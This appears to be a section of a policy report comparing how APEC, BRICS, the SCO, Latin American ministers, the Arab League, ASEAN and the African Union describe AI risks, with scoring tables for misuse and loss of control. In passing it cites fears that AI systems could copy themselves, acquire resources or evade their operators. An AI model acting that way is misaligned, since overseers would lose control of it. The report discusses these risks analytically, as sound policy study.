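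Translation may have created part of the difference. If Chen was speaking Chinese, the word was probably *anquan*, which can mean either "safe" or "secure". Chen's remark closely follows two headings the Chengdu forum used in July, "secure development and deployment" and "responsible adoption of AI applications". Chen may have been describing what members had already agreed in Chengdu, and an interpreter or reporter may have chosen "safe" where APEC's English text has "secure". Translation may also explain "safe and trusted" in China's draft, but this is less likely because that phrase comes from an account of APEC's own English release.

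The digital ministers plan to meet next in Viet Nam in 2027, which will help separate the host's influence from that of the two largest members, the United States and China. As a member of ASEAN, Viet Nam has already agreed to a guide that defines safety and security separately. If APEC calls for safe AI in its next texts while the United States and China are still at odds, that would suggest the host has more influence over the wording than the evidence so far shows.

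## How do BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation link AI security to sovereignty?

Leaders of BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) link AI security to sovereignty, a state's authority to run its own affairs without outside interference. On this view, a country is secure if it can use and regulate AI without depending on foreign governments or companies, and if nobody can use AI against it.

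BRICS leaders adopted the longest of the two groups' texts on AI, the *Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. SCO leaders adopted a short declaration on AI in Tianjin, China, on 1 September 2025. Both groups addressed AI again in September 2026, the SCO in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, and BRICS in New Delhi, but only in a small part of their general declarations.

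### Safety as a national right

In April 2025, BRICS foreign ministers tied AI to national rules, sovereignty and security, according to CADE's *AI governance takes center stage as BRICS ministers sign new declaration*. BRICS leaders later made "digital sovereignty" one of their main principles in Rio. They supported all countries' right to write their own AI rules, train their own researchers, become technologically autonomous, protect their data and ensure the "safety and security of their citizens from AI risks".

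"Security" here means protecting people from threats that AI creates, which is the national government's responsibility. Under the Rio principle, a Brazilian regulator would decide what is safe enough for Brazilians, even if the developer in California or Hangzhou disagreed, whereas ASEAN's guide lets developers and deployers decide what level of risk is acceptable.

The leaders list fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation as kinds of misuse. They want developers to design AI systems so that people can detect and prevent such misuse, but they assign no organisation to check that they do. They do not mention AI help with biological or chemical weapons. At the summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, focused on fakes and called for global standards to verify where digital content comes from, according to PMIndia's *PM's statement during the BRICS session*.

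In their paragraph on fakes, the leaders warn of manipulated public opinion, "incitement of social unrest" and lost trust in public institutions. These are harms to society and the state, and they don't cover a typical victim of the technology, such as a teenager whose classmates circulate a sexual deepfake of her.

Much more of the statement concerns bias, jobs, the environment, access to data and the misuse of cultural heritage. The guidelines exclude military AI, since they "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain". This probably made agreement easier, because Russia was at war in Ukraine when it accepted the text and any limit on military AI would have affected Russia directly.

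The leaders promise "ultimate authority and oversight from humans", which is firmer than ASEAN's approach of allowing companies to leave people out of low-risk decisions. They also worry that excessive reliance on AI may affect how people think and decide, a concern close to passive loss of control. But they describe AI as a tool throughout and do not consider what would happen if human oversight failed. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates already knew of this risk, having signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "issues of control".

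The leaders also devote a paragraph to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They call for a "prudent approach" in the heading, but the danger they describe is that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could increase inequality and "create new forms of technological dependence". They want responsible AGI research that speeds up growth, especially in developing countries. Sharing AGI among more countries would ease this worry, but it would not reduce the risk of losing control of such a system. It might increase that risk, because more developers would each have to control one.

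Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, which are partner countries rather than full members, also endorsed the statement, D'Auria reported for the Brazilian presidency of BRICS. Malaysia was promoting ASEAN's AI Safety Network at the time, so its government evidently saw no conflict between digital sovereignty and regional work on safety.

### Growth in New Delhi

The BRICS foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement in May 2026 because the war in Iran divided them, according to a report reproduced in Backer's *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026). India, as chair, issued a statement instead. It covered AI's economic opportunities and international cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*.

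The leaders did reach agreement in September. In the New Delhi Declaration, they say AI offers "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). According to *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026), People's Daily Online's Chinese summary of the declaration, they also consider AI crucial to a fair and prosperous future for the Global South and value the yearly AI conference in Shanghai. The summary mentions no risks from AI, but it may have left them out, so it is better evidence of what the leaders emphasised than of what they omitted.

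Sovereignty appears in the declaration's general passages. In the English text reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), the leaders describe the United Nations (UN) as central to a system "in which sovereign states cooperate". They condemn economic sanctions that the UN has not authorised and, according to Xinhua's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), list a deeper digital divide among the harms of sanctions. The summary also mentions undersea cables, which the leaders regard as a foundation of international digital links. In this sense, a country that loses access to cables, chips or cloud services has a security problem even if no AI system has malfunctioned.

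*BRICS Summit 2026* (Dash, 2026) reports that Modi made a similar point at the summit, warning against the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals". "Weaponisation" here probably refers to governments withholding supplies to put pressure on others. The warning, given with President Xi Jinping in the audience, could apply to Chinese controls on rare earths as well as American controls on chips.

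### From Tianjin to Bishkek

The SCO's AI declaration from Tianjin is mainly a plan for cooperation. The leaders agreed to connect AI infrastructure, train specialists and encourage investment, according to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. They refer to "potential risks and challenges" without naming any. They want members to develop "safe and responsible AI" together "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", and international rules to balance development and security.

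The translation lists nine of the ten members as signatories. India is missing, and the declaration does not explain why. India had accepted digital sovereignty in Rio two months earlier, so an objection to that principle is an unlikely reason.

In a longer general declaration from the same summit, the leaders promised to guard against AI's risks together and improve its "safety, controllability, reliability", among other qualities. They linked this to a roadmap for AI cooperation from June 2025. "Controllability" is the closest any of these SCO texts comes to mentioning loss of control, but the word is ambiguous. In Chinese technology policy, "secure and controllable" has long described equipment that foreign suppliers cannot use for spying or cut off. Officials could therefore support controllable AI because they want people to stay in charge of it or because they want to prevent foreign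 control.

In Bishkek, the SCO's leaders were more specific about misuse. According to the official Chinese text of their declaration, *上海合作组织二十五周年比什凯克宣言*, members must ensure that AI is used safely and responsibly. They must not allow anyone to misuse it to deliberately endanger human life and health, or to damage the sovereignty, security and territorial integrity of states. The Chinese sentence uses *anquan* both for the "safe" use of AI and for the "security" of states. The leaders then stress the importance of a memorandum on AI cooperation that members signed at the summit.

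The sentence comes between a passage on cybercrime and online terrorism and one on nuclear weapons, so the leaders clearly treated AI as a matter of international security. A few paragraphs later, they support the treaties against chemical and biological weapons and mention a possible international body for biological security. They do not connect either subject with AI, though they could easily have done so there.

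The leaders also oppose the militarisation of information and communication technology but do not mention AI in weapons. This omission is notable because the organisation's members hold joint military exercises and its declaration covers missile defence and weapons in space.

India seems to have accepted the sentence in the Bishkek declaration. The declaration attributes it to "the member states" without exception, but lists only eight countries as supporters of China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, leaving India out. Modi attended the summit, according to SCO's *The 26th Meeting of the Council of Heads of State* (2026).

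The table gives each text's level of mention, from 0 to 3. The Tianjin column covers both declarations from that summit.

| Risk | BRICS, Rio 2025 | SCO, Tianjin 2025 | SCO, Bishkek 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse in general | 3, but only just | 0 | 3 |
| AI help with biological or chemical weapons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Military AI | 0, outside the scope | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 1 at most | 0 |
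| Unequal control of AGI | 2 | 0 | 0 |

### What sovereignty requires

Four demands recur in the two groups' texts. The SCO foreign ministers' statement of July 2026 gives the clearest short version of one of them, the demand for control over technology, though it does not mention AI (SCO, 2026).

| Demand | BRICS, Rio 2025 | SCO |
|---|---|---|
| Control over data and infrastructure | "technological autonomy", "data sovereignty" | Foreign ministers, 2026: "technological sovereignty of states" |
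| Non-interference | AI governance must "respect sovereignty" | Bishkek, 2026: no interference under the pretext of human rights |
| Equal access | "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI" | Tianjin, 2025: "the equal right to develop and use AI" |
| A central role for the UN | "with the United Nations at its core" | Tianjin, 2025: "central role of the United Nations in AI decision-making" |

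Control over data and infrastructure is the most practical of these. If a country's hospital records are stored on servers abroad, a foreign court or government may be able to access them, and a foreign company may train its models on them. In Rio, the BRICS leaders also wanted developing countries to have "safe, and secure access to quality data". Governments therefore want to keep their own data at home while gaining access to other countries' data, but they can reasonably ask for both only if they all agree on terms for sharing.

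Equal access to AI is part of security because a country that cannot obtain AI gains little from the right to regulate it. The Rio statement calls for easier access to AI's "critical components", which would have to include the advanced chips that American export controls keep from China.

A central role for the UN is compatible with non-interference in practice, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it and developing countries are a majority in the General Assembly. Russia, Iran, Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa did not sign the Bletchley Declaration, but all of them have a vote at the UN. The BRICS leaders wrote that fragmented and duplicated AI governance "must be avoided at all costs", which is stronger language than they use about any risk from AI itself. The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*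 (2026) reports that China founded a separate world AI organisation with 28 other countries a year later, which is hard to reconcile with the leaders' call to avoid fragmentation.

### How far China's framework reached

China has described the risks of AI in far more detail at home. In September 2025, a national cybersecurity standards committee and other Chinese bodies published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, non-binding guidance for companies and regulators. The framework does not rule out that future AI systems will acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and compete with humans for control. It also warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it includes preventing loss of control among its principles. On these points it is closer to the frontier-safety texts than to anything BRICS or the SCO has adopted.

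The framework's later edition can have had only limited influence on the summit texts, because it appeared two weeks after the Tianjin summit and two months after Rio. Only the first edition, from September 2024, was public when leaders adopted those texts, and it also discussed loss of control. Chinese diplomats may have known the draft of the later edition, but the wording of both summit texts can be explained without assuming that they did.

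The Tianjin leaders wanted AI to be controllable and trustworthy, and the framework contains both ideas. But these ideas are common in Chinese policy, and the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, is a closer match. It called for equal rights to develop and use AI, equal attention to development and security, and respect for other countries' sovereignty. All three ideas later appeared in the SCO's texts. The initiative also called for AI to remain under human control at all times, but the Tianjin leaders kept only "controllability" from that.

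China's influence on the SCO is therefore easy to see in the passages on sovereignty and access but hard to find in those on technical risk. Bishkek is the better test, because the second edition of the framework had been public for almost a year by then. The leaders could have borrowed a line on AI systems that escape control or on knowledge of weapons, but they adopted a sentence about deliberate misuse instead. Either China did not propose such a line or another member did not want it. There is even less sign of the framework in the BRICS leaders' text from Rio, where the only paragraph on highly advanced AI concerns dependence, which had been a theme for Brazil and India as much as for China.

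### Protection from dependence, or from scrutiny?

On a sympathetic reading, sovereignty protects weaker states. Suppose Ethiopia's tax authority relied on a model hosted by a foreign company. The company could raise its prices, retire the model or cut off the service because its government imposed sanctions. Ethiopian officials would have no say in these decisions and might not have a copy of the model. A plan for local data centres, open models and trained staff would give them an alternative. *全球南方视角下的大金砖人工智能合作* (Jiang, 2026), a report on AI cooperation in BRICS from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes escape from rich countries' technological restraints and monopoly over rules as a security need. European governments make a milder version of this argument when they call for digital sovereignty and less dependence on American companies.

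The frontier-safety texts contain no answer to this serious argument. A model can pass every safety test and still leave a country vulnerable to its supplier's decisions.

However, these remedies may only change which supplier members depend on. The Bishkek summit approved a concept for regional data centres and computing capacity, and China announced an AI application centre with SCO countries and 100 technology projects over three years, according to CADE's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security*. A Kyrgyz ministry that moved its records from an American cloud service to a centre full of Chinese equipment would still depend on a much larger country. Uzbekistan's proposal for an open dataset in the members' languages is more promising in this respect, because smaller members could build on it without a supplier's permission. Pakistan, which took over the chair,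 proposed a framework for "sovereign AI infrastructure".

National ownership does not make an AI model safe. A nationally owned model can help a criminal or escape its operators' control just as a foreign one can, and a small country may have fewer people able to notice when this happens.

Governments may be using sovereignty to protect themselves from criticism, and most of the evidence for this suspicion is in the Bishkek declaration. In it, the leaders reaffirm that human rights are universal but reject their use as a pretext for interference. They insist on "cyber sovereignty", a state's authority over the internet on its territory, and treat satellite internet without official permission as a breach of international telecommunications law. They also call it unacceptable to stigmatise members' state agencies. The foreign ministers wrote in July that attempts to "discredit the government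 agencies" of members contradict international law.

If police in an SCO country used facial recognition to identify people at a peaceful protest, and a foreign human rights group published an investigation, the government could answer that the group was discrediting a state agency and interfering in internal affairs. The Bishkek text would support both claims. If witnesses tried to send their evidence through an unlicensed satellite link, the same text would support disconnecting them. Its sentence on AI misuse would offer the protesters little help unless the police also deliberately endangered someone's life or health, because the rest of that sentence concerns harm to states.

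The leaders may not have written these clauses with AI surveillance in mind. Most are positions that SCO members have long applied to elections, courts and the press. But they appear in the same declaration as a rule on AI, so a government could cite the clauses and the rule together.

Governments would find it harder to use the Rio statement to deflect scrutiny. In it, BRICS leaders affirm fundamental rights, privacy and personal data protection, and they want independent audits for bias. They support open-source development partly so that researchers can "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" AI systems. BRICS includes Brazil, India and South Africa, where courts and journalists regularly challenge the government, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the leaders want countries to address AI's risks "in accordance with national policies and security considerations". An interior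 ministry could cite that phrase to keep auditors away from a surveillance system.

The two readings are compatible, since a government can depend on foreign technology and use it to watch its own citizens. In practice, they differ on whether anyone outside the government may examine the AI systems it uses. The Rio leaders offer researchers some encouragement to do this, but the Bishkek leaders offer none. Neither group has given foreign inspectors a right to test a dangerous model, so a neighbouring country worried about one would need the owner's permission to examine it.

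## What do Latin American and Arab groupings count as AI risks?

Ministers from Latin America and the Caribbean drew on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, as did the Arab League's AI charter, but their lists of risks differ a good deal. The Latin American ministers start from people's rights and inequality, while the Arab League starts from language, culture and dependence on foreign technology. The Arab League also mentions a fear that AI will get out of control, which the Latin American ministers' 2023 and 2024 declarations omit.

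### Safety among the human rights

Ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean adopted the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) at a summit in Chile on 23 and 24 October. In their view, some uses of AI threaten human rights and cause fear and uncertainty about work, privacy, democracy and new inequalities. They add that AI without safeguards can reinforce discrimination and gender bias and widen gaps within and between countries.

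These harms can occur without a crime or a malfunction. Suppose a bank in Lima uses a model that turns down most applicants from poor districts. The model may meet every target the bank set and still leave those applicants worse off. The ministers consider states best placed to regulate AI and are open to rules that apply before any harm occurs. They also expect companies to look for adverse effects and to prevent, reduce or repair them.

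The ministers list "seguridad y protección" among the cross-cutting principles of human rights, alongside privacy, equality and human oversight. They took the phrase from UNESCO, whose English text has "safety and security", so UNESCO's Spanish version uses *seguridad* for safety and *protección* for security. The ministers define neither word. But if safety belongs with human rights, a person can claim it, whereas ASEAN's guides treat it as a procedure that a company carries out.

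The Santiago text does not mention deliberate misuse of AI, not even disinformation. It mentions human oversight only as a principle and does not consider what would happen if that oversight failed. Severe misuse and loss of control both score 0 on the scale from 0 to 3. The text comes closest to addressing either risk in a paragraph where the ministers admit that nobody has yet imagined many of the possible scenarios, and call it imperative to analyse potential ones with scientists.

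Chile signed the Bletchley Declaration eight days after it hosted the Santiago summit, so its officials can hardly have been unaware of frontier risks.

### A roadmap of studies and guides

At a second summit, in October 2024, ministers adopted the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024). It mentions safety once, in a list of areas that AI affects ("ethics, safety and equity"). The attached *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) is more concrete, with eleven planned outputs covering regulation, skills and work, vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure. Most are studies, guides or workshops, and all but one had a deadline of 12 months.

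Misuse first appears in the Latin American process here, as disinformation. The ministers planned a working subgroup where national institutions would share methods for countering AI-amplified disinformation, especially around elections. Disinformation therefore scores 3. Cyberattacks score 1 at most, because the ministers mention "digital security" only in a list of matters that need safeguards. Loss of control and AI help with weapons still score 0.

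One output of the roadmap is a study of racism and discrimination in "public security", meaning policing, which covers the AI applications that police forces use. If a face recognition system in Bogotá repeatedly matched innocent Black men to photographs of suspects, the researchers would count the police system as the danger. In the SCO's Bishkek declaration, by contrast, security means protecting state agencies.

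The ministers cite a 2020 estimate that automation threatens more than 25% of jobs in the region, compared with an OECD average of 14%. The estimate does not count jobs that AI creates, and it predates ChatGPT and similar tools. The ministers respond with a framework for teaching people about AI and a series of workshops for government leaders. That is less than they suggested in Santiago, where they called for monitoring AI's effects on workers and considering ways to protect them. They also objected there to a future in which the region supplies only raw data and poorly rewarded labelling work.

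One study would measure AI's harm to the environment through its water use, electricity use and greenhouse gas emissions. A separate guide would show governments how AI can help them deal with disasters and protect ecosystems.

Seventeen countries signed another Latin American text, the *Cartagena de Indias Declaration*, in August 2024. The OECD summarises it as a commitment to AI governance that respects human rights, sustainability and gender equity. The Latin American Parliament (Parlatino), an assembly of national legislators, went further on weapons. Its *Declaracion sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) calls autonomous weapons a serious danger to peace and security. The legislators do not speak for the region's governments, which probably made this easier to write.

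### Disinformation leads in Santo Domingo

The ministers had resolved in Montevideo to meet every year, but the third summit took place only in June 2026, in the Dominican Republic. The OECD's summary of the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) describes a move from planning to implementation, with a new roadmap for 2026 and 2027 covering the same five areas. The main new outputs are a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI, and a playbook for responding quickly to incidents. Others include an online course on gender and AI and a regional standard for data infrastructure.

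More than 20 countries agreed to the roadmap, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026). Neither account mentions AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. Both are only summaries, but the five areas have stayed the same since 2024 while AI has changed a great deal.

Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning in Uruguay, told SciDev.Net that the word "sovereignty" is absent from the agreement. The ministers in Montevideo had called their roadmap a way to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty", so the theme weakened in Latin America while growing stronger in the African Union. The Argentine computer scientist Luciana Benotti raised the related concern that careless adoption of AI by schools and media could make people's thinking more uniform and erase the region's historical memory.

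### Fourteen risks in the Arab League's charter

Benotti's concern is close to the main theme of the Arab League's texts. The League has an AI strategy and an ethics charter, which it endorsed in the same year, according to an Egyptian minister cited in Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt proposes Arab AI Council to strengthen regional cooperation*. A United Nations commission for the region had earlier published a *Proposal for a unified Arab strategic vision for artificial intelligence* (2021), which named Arabic language processing, health care, disaster management and cybersecurity among the fields for cooperation. The OECD's short entry on the strategy, under *AI initiatives from Arab League*, mentions human rights, data protection, cybercrime and the safe use of AI, but does not define safe use.

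The *Arab Charter on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is much more detailed. A League working group wrote it after Palestine put forward a first proposal. It offers guidance and does not replace national law.

The drafters open their introduction by reporting growing fears that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence and go out of control. They suggest that the progress visible so far may be only the tip of the iceberg. This statement of the fear is plainer than any in ASEAN's guide, and it helps explain why the League wanted a charter. But the drafters do not describe how control might be lost, and their remedy is a general call for ethical and legal rules that keep up with the technology. Loss of control scores 1 in this passage, against 2 in ASEAN's guide.

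The drafters then list fourteen risks. Many, such as bias, unemployment, loss of privacy and environmental damage, would fit into the Latin American texts. Less common ones include weaker critical thinking in students who let AI do their homework, and the difficulty of deciding who is legally responsible when an autonomous system causes harm.

One of the fourteen listed risks is severe misuse, including the possibility that extremist groups could use AI to develop smart weapons or other tools that threaten society and international peace. No Latin American ministerial text from 2023 or 2024 contains a comparable warning. This warning is still far from those in frontier-safety texts, because "smart weapons" could mean a drone that finds its own target as easily as a toxin. The score for weapons is 1 here too.

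The Arab document separately lists dangers specific to the region. AI content could marginalise Arabic and Arab heritage, or spread ideas that conflict with Arab and Islamic values. Permanent reliance on imported technology could weaken states' digital sovereignty, a principle that Egypt and the United Arab Emirates also support in BRICS. The document treats bias partly as a threat to states, since somebody could exploit it to harm particular countries. In the Latin American roadmap, the victims of bias are women, ethnic groups and the poor.

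ALECSO, the League's organisation for education, culture and science, had published its own charter a month earlier. Most of the seven "risks and challenges" in ALECSO (2025) are obstacles to using AI, such as weak networks, missing laws and low research budgets. The exception is cybersecurity, where ALECSO warns that even novices could use AI to carry out attacks. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar concern about novices and biological weapons.

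One Arab project responds to the risk of depending on foreign technology. In April 2026 the Arab ICT Organization, which had helped prepare the League's charter, announced a pilot in five countries to build AI systems under full national control, according to the Arab Federation for Digital Economy's *Artificial Intelligence News and its Importance in the Digital Economy*. The organization's partner is MeetKai, an international company. The project will achieve its aim only if the five governments can run and repair the systems without MeetKai.

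### Public values and working systems

Arabic distinguishes safety from security more clearly than everyday Spanish does. *Amn* is the usual word for national security and cybersecurity, while *salama* means safety or soundness. The digital safety principle in the Arab League's charter uses both words. Under this principle, developers and operators should meet safety standards at every stage and report security breaches to the authorities immediately. These demands are technical, and the duty to report is more specific than anything on safety in the Santiago or Montevideo declarations. But the principle also requires AI to serve the public good and respect society's values, so even a chatbot that never failed and couldn't be hacked might violate it.

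Under a related principle, AI should only assist people in important decisions, and a human official must always make the final call. This would help prevent a ministry from letting software decide who receives a pension. Like the levels of supervision in ASEAN's 2024 Guide, it would be of little use against a system that could evade its operators.

The six Gulf states' ministerial committee for e-government has issued its own guide. Bahrain's government summarised the guide when adopting it, in the press release *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025). According to the release, the guide requires respect for human dignity, Islamic principles and the Gulf states' national identity. Its core principles are human autonomy, safe and reliable systems, justice without discrimination, and privacy and data security. The Daily Tribune's *Ethical AI Gets Bahrain Boost*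 uses "system integrity" where the release uses "system safety and reliability". Both are probably translations of *salama*.

In the manual, safety is mainly a technical property, as expected from officials who need online public services, such as licence renewal, to give correct answers and stay online. The list of principles in the press release is not enough to show whether the manual also covers cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. "Human autonomy" could mean a person's freedom to choose or human control over machines.

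Gulf prosecutors approved a more specialised text on AI in their own work. It is meant to make decisions faster, more accurate and fairer, according to Zawya's *GCC attorneys general approve use of artificial intelligence ethics document*. All of this guidance is voluntary. *AI Governance in the GCC States*, which compares six national strategies, finds the same "soft regulation" across the Gulf.

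The table compares the Latin American ministers' texts with the Arab League's charter on subjects that matter to at least one of them.

| Subject | Latin American and Caribbean ministers, 2023–2024 | Arab League charter, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | The basis of AI policy | One basis among several, with religion and Arab identity |
| Language | Not named as a risk | Arabic could lose ground, so the region needs data and models in standard Arabic and its dialects |
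| Work | Automation, exclusion of young people, low-value data work | Unemployment, especially without retraining |
| Environment | Water, electricity and emissions | Water, energy and electronic waste, with burdens on societies that gain little from AI |

The difference on language makes sense for Spanish and Portuguese, which have a great deal of text online, but it is harder to justify for Quechua or Guaraní, whose speakers face the same problem the Arab League describes.

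### One fake video, two tests

Both groups worry about deepfakes, and they would agree about the worst cases. If a fake video released two days before an election showed an official announcing that the vote had been postponed, the Latin American ministers would see an attack on voters' rights and democracy. The Arab League's drafters, who mention both public trust and the stability of states, would also see a threat to order. Officials in both groups would want to expose the fake quickly.

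In practice, the Latin American approach requires evidence that content is false, while the Arab one can also rest on a clash of values. The Arab League's charter contains a principle on resisting "digital Westernisation", which forbids using AI to manipulate people's thinking by imposing ideas out of keeping with Arab societies. Suppose a foreign chatbot gives a young woman in Amman accurate advice about divorce, in a tone that treats it as an ordinary choice. A disinformation specialist working from the Latin American roadmap would have nothing to correct, but an official could try to apply the Arab League's principle without showing that any of the advice was wrong.

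The values test is easier for a government to abuse, because officials decide what the values are. But it covers a problem that fact-checkers miss, since a model trained mostly on American text can favour one way of life without stating anything untrue. The Latin American test is also open to abuse, because the 2024 roadmap does not define disinformation and a government under pressure could apply the word to its critics. Software cannot judge what counts as disinformation either, as Benotti points out, because there is no mathematical way to tell true output from false.

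The Arab League's charter is more specific about protecting children than the Latin American ministers' 2024 roadmap. The ministers wrote that governments must protect children online, but none of the roadmap's eleven outputs is devoted to them. The charter calls for strict ethical rules and monitoring wherever AI systems deal with children, women, disabled people or the elderly. If classmates made a sexual deepfake of a fourteen-year-old girl, her parents could cite that principle, but they would still need a national law to act on it.

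## Which risks come first, and how often do misuse and loss of control appear?

ASEAN, the African Union, APEC, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), the Arab League and the Latin American ministers have each adopted at least one text that mentions the misuse of AI, usually fraud or disinformation. Only three of the seven mention loss of control in their main AI texts, and none links it to an action. These totals depend on what counts as a mention.

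### Rules for scoring

Five rules keep the levels of mention, from 0 (absent) to 3 (tied to an action or a responsible body), comparable between texts:

- Only the text counts. What its authors said in speeches or signed elsewhere does not.
- A risk gets the highest level it reaches anywhere in the text, even in a single clause.
- If the authors name a protection but not the danger, the score is 1 at most. "ICT security", for example, implies cyberattacks without mentioning them.
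- An action counts only if the authors direct it at that risk, or at a kind of harm that clearly includes it. A promise to address "these risks" is not enough, because it would lift everything on a list to 3.
- "Weapons" means AI help with making weapons, such as a toxin. Weapons that choose their own targets are a separate matter.

The scores are one reader's judgement, and a second reader could easily score some texts a level higher or lower. (Iluobe and Selvan's ratings of African strategies have the same weakness.) A one-level gap between two texts therefore means little, but a three-level gap is hard to attribute to one reader's judgement.

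### Does ASEAN's guide reach level 3 on loss of control?

ASEAN's Expanded Guide is the most difficult text to score, and a 2 is slightly generous but fair. It names the risk as a concern about "controllability", which is enough for a 1. It also summarises what experts think of the risk, but this explains the debate more than the danger, since a reader learns that control might fail but not how.

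A 3 would require an action. ASEAN ends its section on frontier risks by calling for "continued study" so that policymakers can learn to manage frontier and systemic risks. This call is too general to count under the fourth rule, and ASEAN does not say who should do the studying.

The guide's section on safety and alignment research is a better candidate for loss of control because it gives ASEAN the task of bringing researchers together. The section also says that experts are still debating technical methods "to guarantee system behaviours", which is close to the problem of control, but it never mentions control itself. Elsewhere, the guide treats controllability and value-alignment as separate concerns, so research on alignment counts towards misalignment and not towards loss of control.

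A plan to share AI safety research is not enough to rate loss of control at 3, because ASEAN defines safety as reducing risks in general to an acceptable level. In many laboratories, safety research does include research on control. But if the plan were enough, it would also raise the rating for weapons to 3, although the guide contains no measure against them.

Another passage asks for "human accountability and control" over generative AI, meaning that managers should supervise how their own organisation builds and uses a system. It does not discuss what to do if a system evades its supervisors. Loss of control therefore stays at 2, while misalignment reaches 3 because one recommendation uses the word "alignment".

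The guide's section on frontier risks is 417 words long, about 3% of the text, and fits on one of more than fifty pages. Much of that page is about scams, jobs and the environment. Loss of control gets 75 words and misalignment 43, together less than 1% of the guide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) has about eight pages on loss of control, more than on any of the other seven subjects in its chapter on risks.

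In APEC's Chengdu statement, the ministers mention the misuse of AI once, without explaining it, and do not mention loss of control.

### Scores for the main texts

The table applies the same rules to the main AI texts of ASEAN, the African Union (AU) and APEC, and to the two frontier-safety texts. The report by Bengio and colleagues makes no policy recommendations, so it can score at most 2. Its row shows which risks its chapter on risks covers and does not rank the report below ASEAN's texts.

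| Text | Scams and disinformation | Bias | Privacy | Jobs | Foreign suppliers | Cyberattack | Weapons | Loss of control | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN, Expanded Guide, 2025 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| African Union, strategy, 2024 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| APEC leaders, AI Initiative, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| APEC ministers, Chengdu, 2026 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
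| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Deception, in the form of scams, fakes and disinformation, is the strongest candidate for the top risk in the regional texts. It scores 3 in all of them except APEC's AI Initiative, which names hardly any risks. The African Union gives disinformation its own section, which is about as long as the one on safety and security and has more practical detail. It wants to finish a regional framework for teaching people to judge what they read and watch, train officials with a UNESCO course, and develop a legal framework for digital platforms. It is also concerned about platforms that keep showing people opinions they already hold.

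The order in which a text lists risks is a poorer guide to its priorities. ASEAN begins with mistakes, such as wrong medical advice. The AU begins with bias in its executive summary but with carbon emissions in its section on risks, so its drafters evidently didn't intend either list as a ranking. The ministers in Chengdu listed data breaches first but expressed "deep concern" only about scams. Bengio and colleagues begin with scams, blackmail and sexual deepfakes. The regional and frontier-safety texts therefore start with much the same harms and differ later.

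The main divide is over weapons, where the AU scores 0, ASEAN 2 and the Bletchley governments 3. A single score for misuse would hide this, because the AU would get a 3 for fraud and cyberattacks and look much like the Bletchley governments. A stricter reader could give the Bletchley governments a 1 on weapons, because their declaration never uses the word "weapon". The 3 is based on their concern about misuse in biotechnology and their demand that developers test for misuse.

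(Autonomous weapons and other military AI, on which the AU scores 3, do not count in this column.)

The AU's row has the sharpest break, with six 3s followed by three 0s. A general reluctance to plan for harm cannot explain the 0s, because the AU document proposes actions for other risks. It calls on governments to assess how AI will affect the labour market, especially for vulnerable groups, and suggests that laws may not yet protect people who work through online platforms. To address bias, it calls for impact assessments before and after an AI system comes into use.

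ASEAN's row is more even, but risks with the same score can get very different amounts of practical help. Bias and misalignment both score 3. For bias, the guide describes two sets of test prompts that a company could use immediately. One has 23,679 prompts about professions, gender, race, religion and politics, and tests whether a model's answers are more negative about some groups than others. The other has more than 100,000 prompts for measuring toxic language. For misalignment, ASEAN recommends only that researchers share their work, and the guide includes no test for whether a model pursues unintended goals.

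The scores for dependence on foreign suppliers show the opposite pattern to those for weapons. The AU explains how foreign technology could undermine national sovereignty, and argues that African governments and companies should provide most of the investment "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities". Both frontier-safety texts score 0. ASEAN scores 1 because it discusses the subject mainly when describing ThaiLLM, a Thai language model on which Thailand's government is spending about US$3 million, partly to rely less on foreign AI. ASEAN also recommends pooling data to improve such models, because foreign ones represent the region's languages and cultures badly. A generous reader might raise the score to 3 for this recommendation, but poor representation would be a problem even if the supply of foreign models were perfectly secure.

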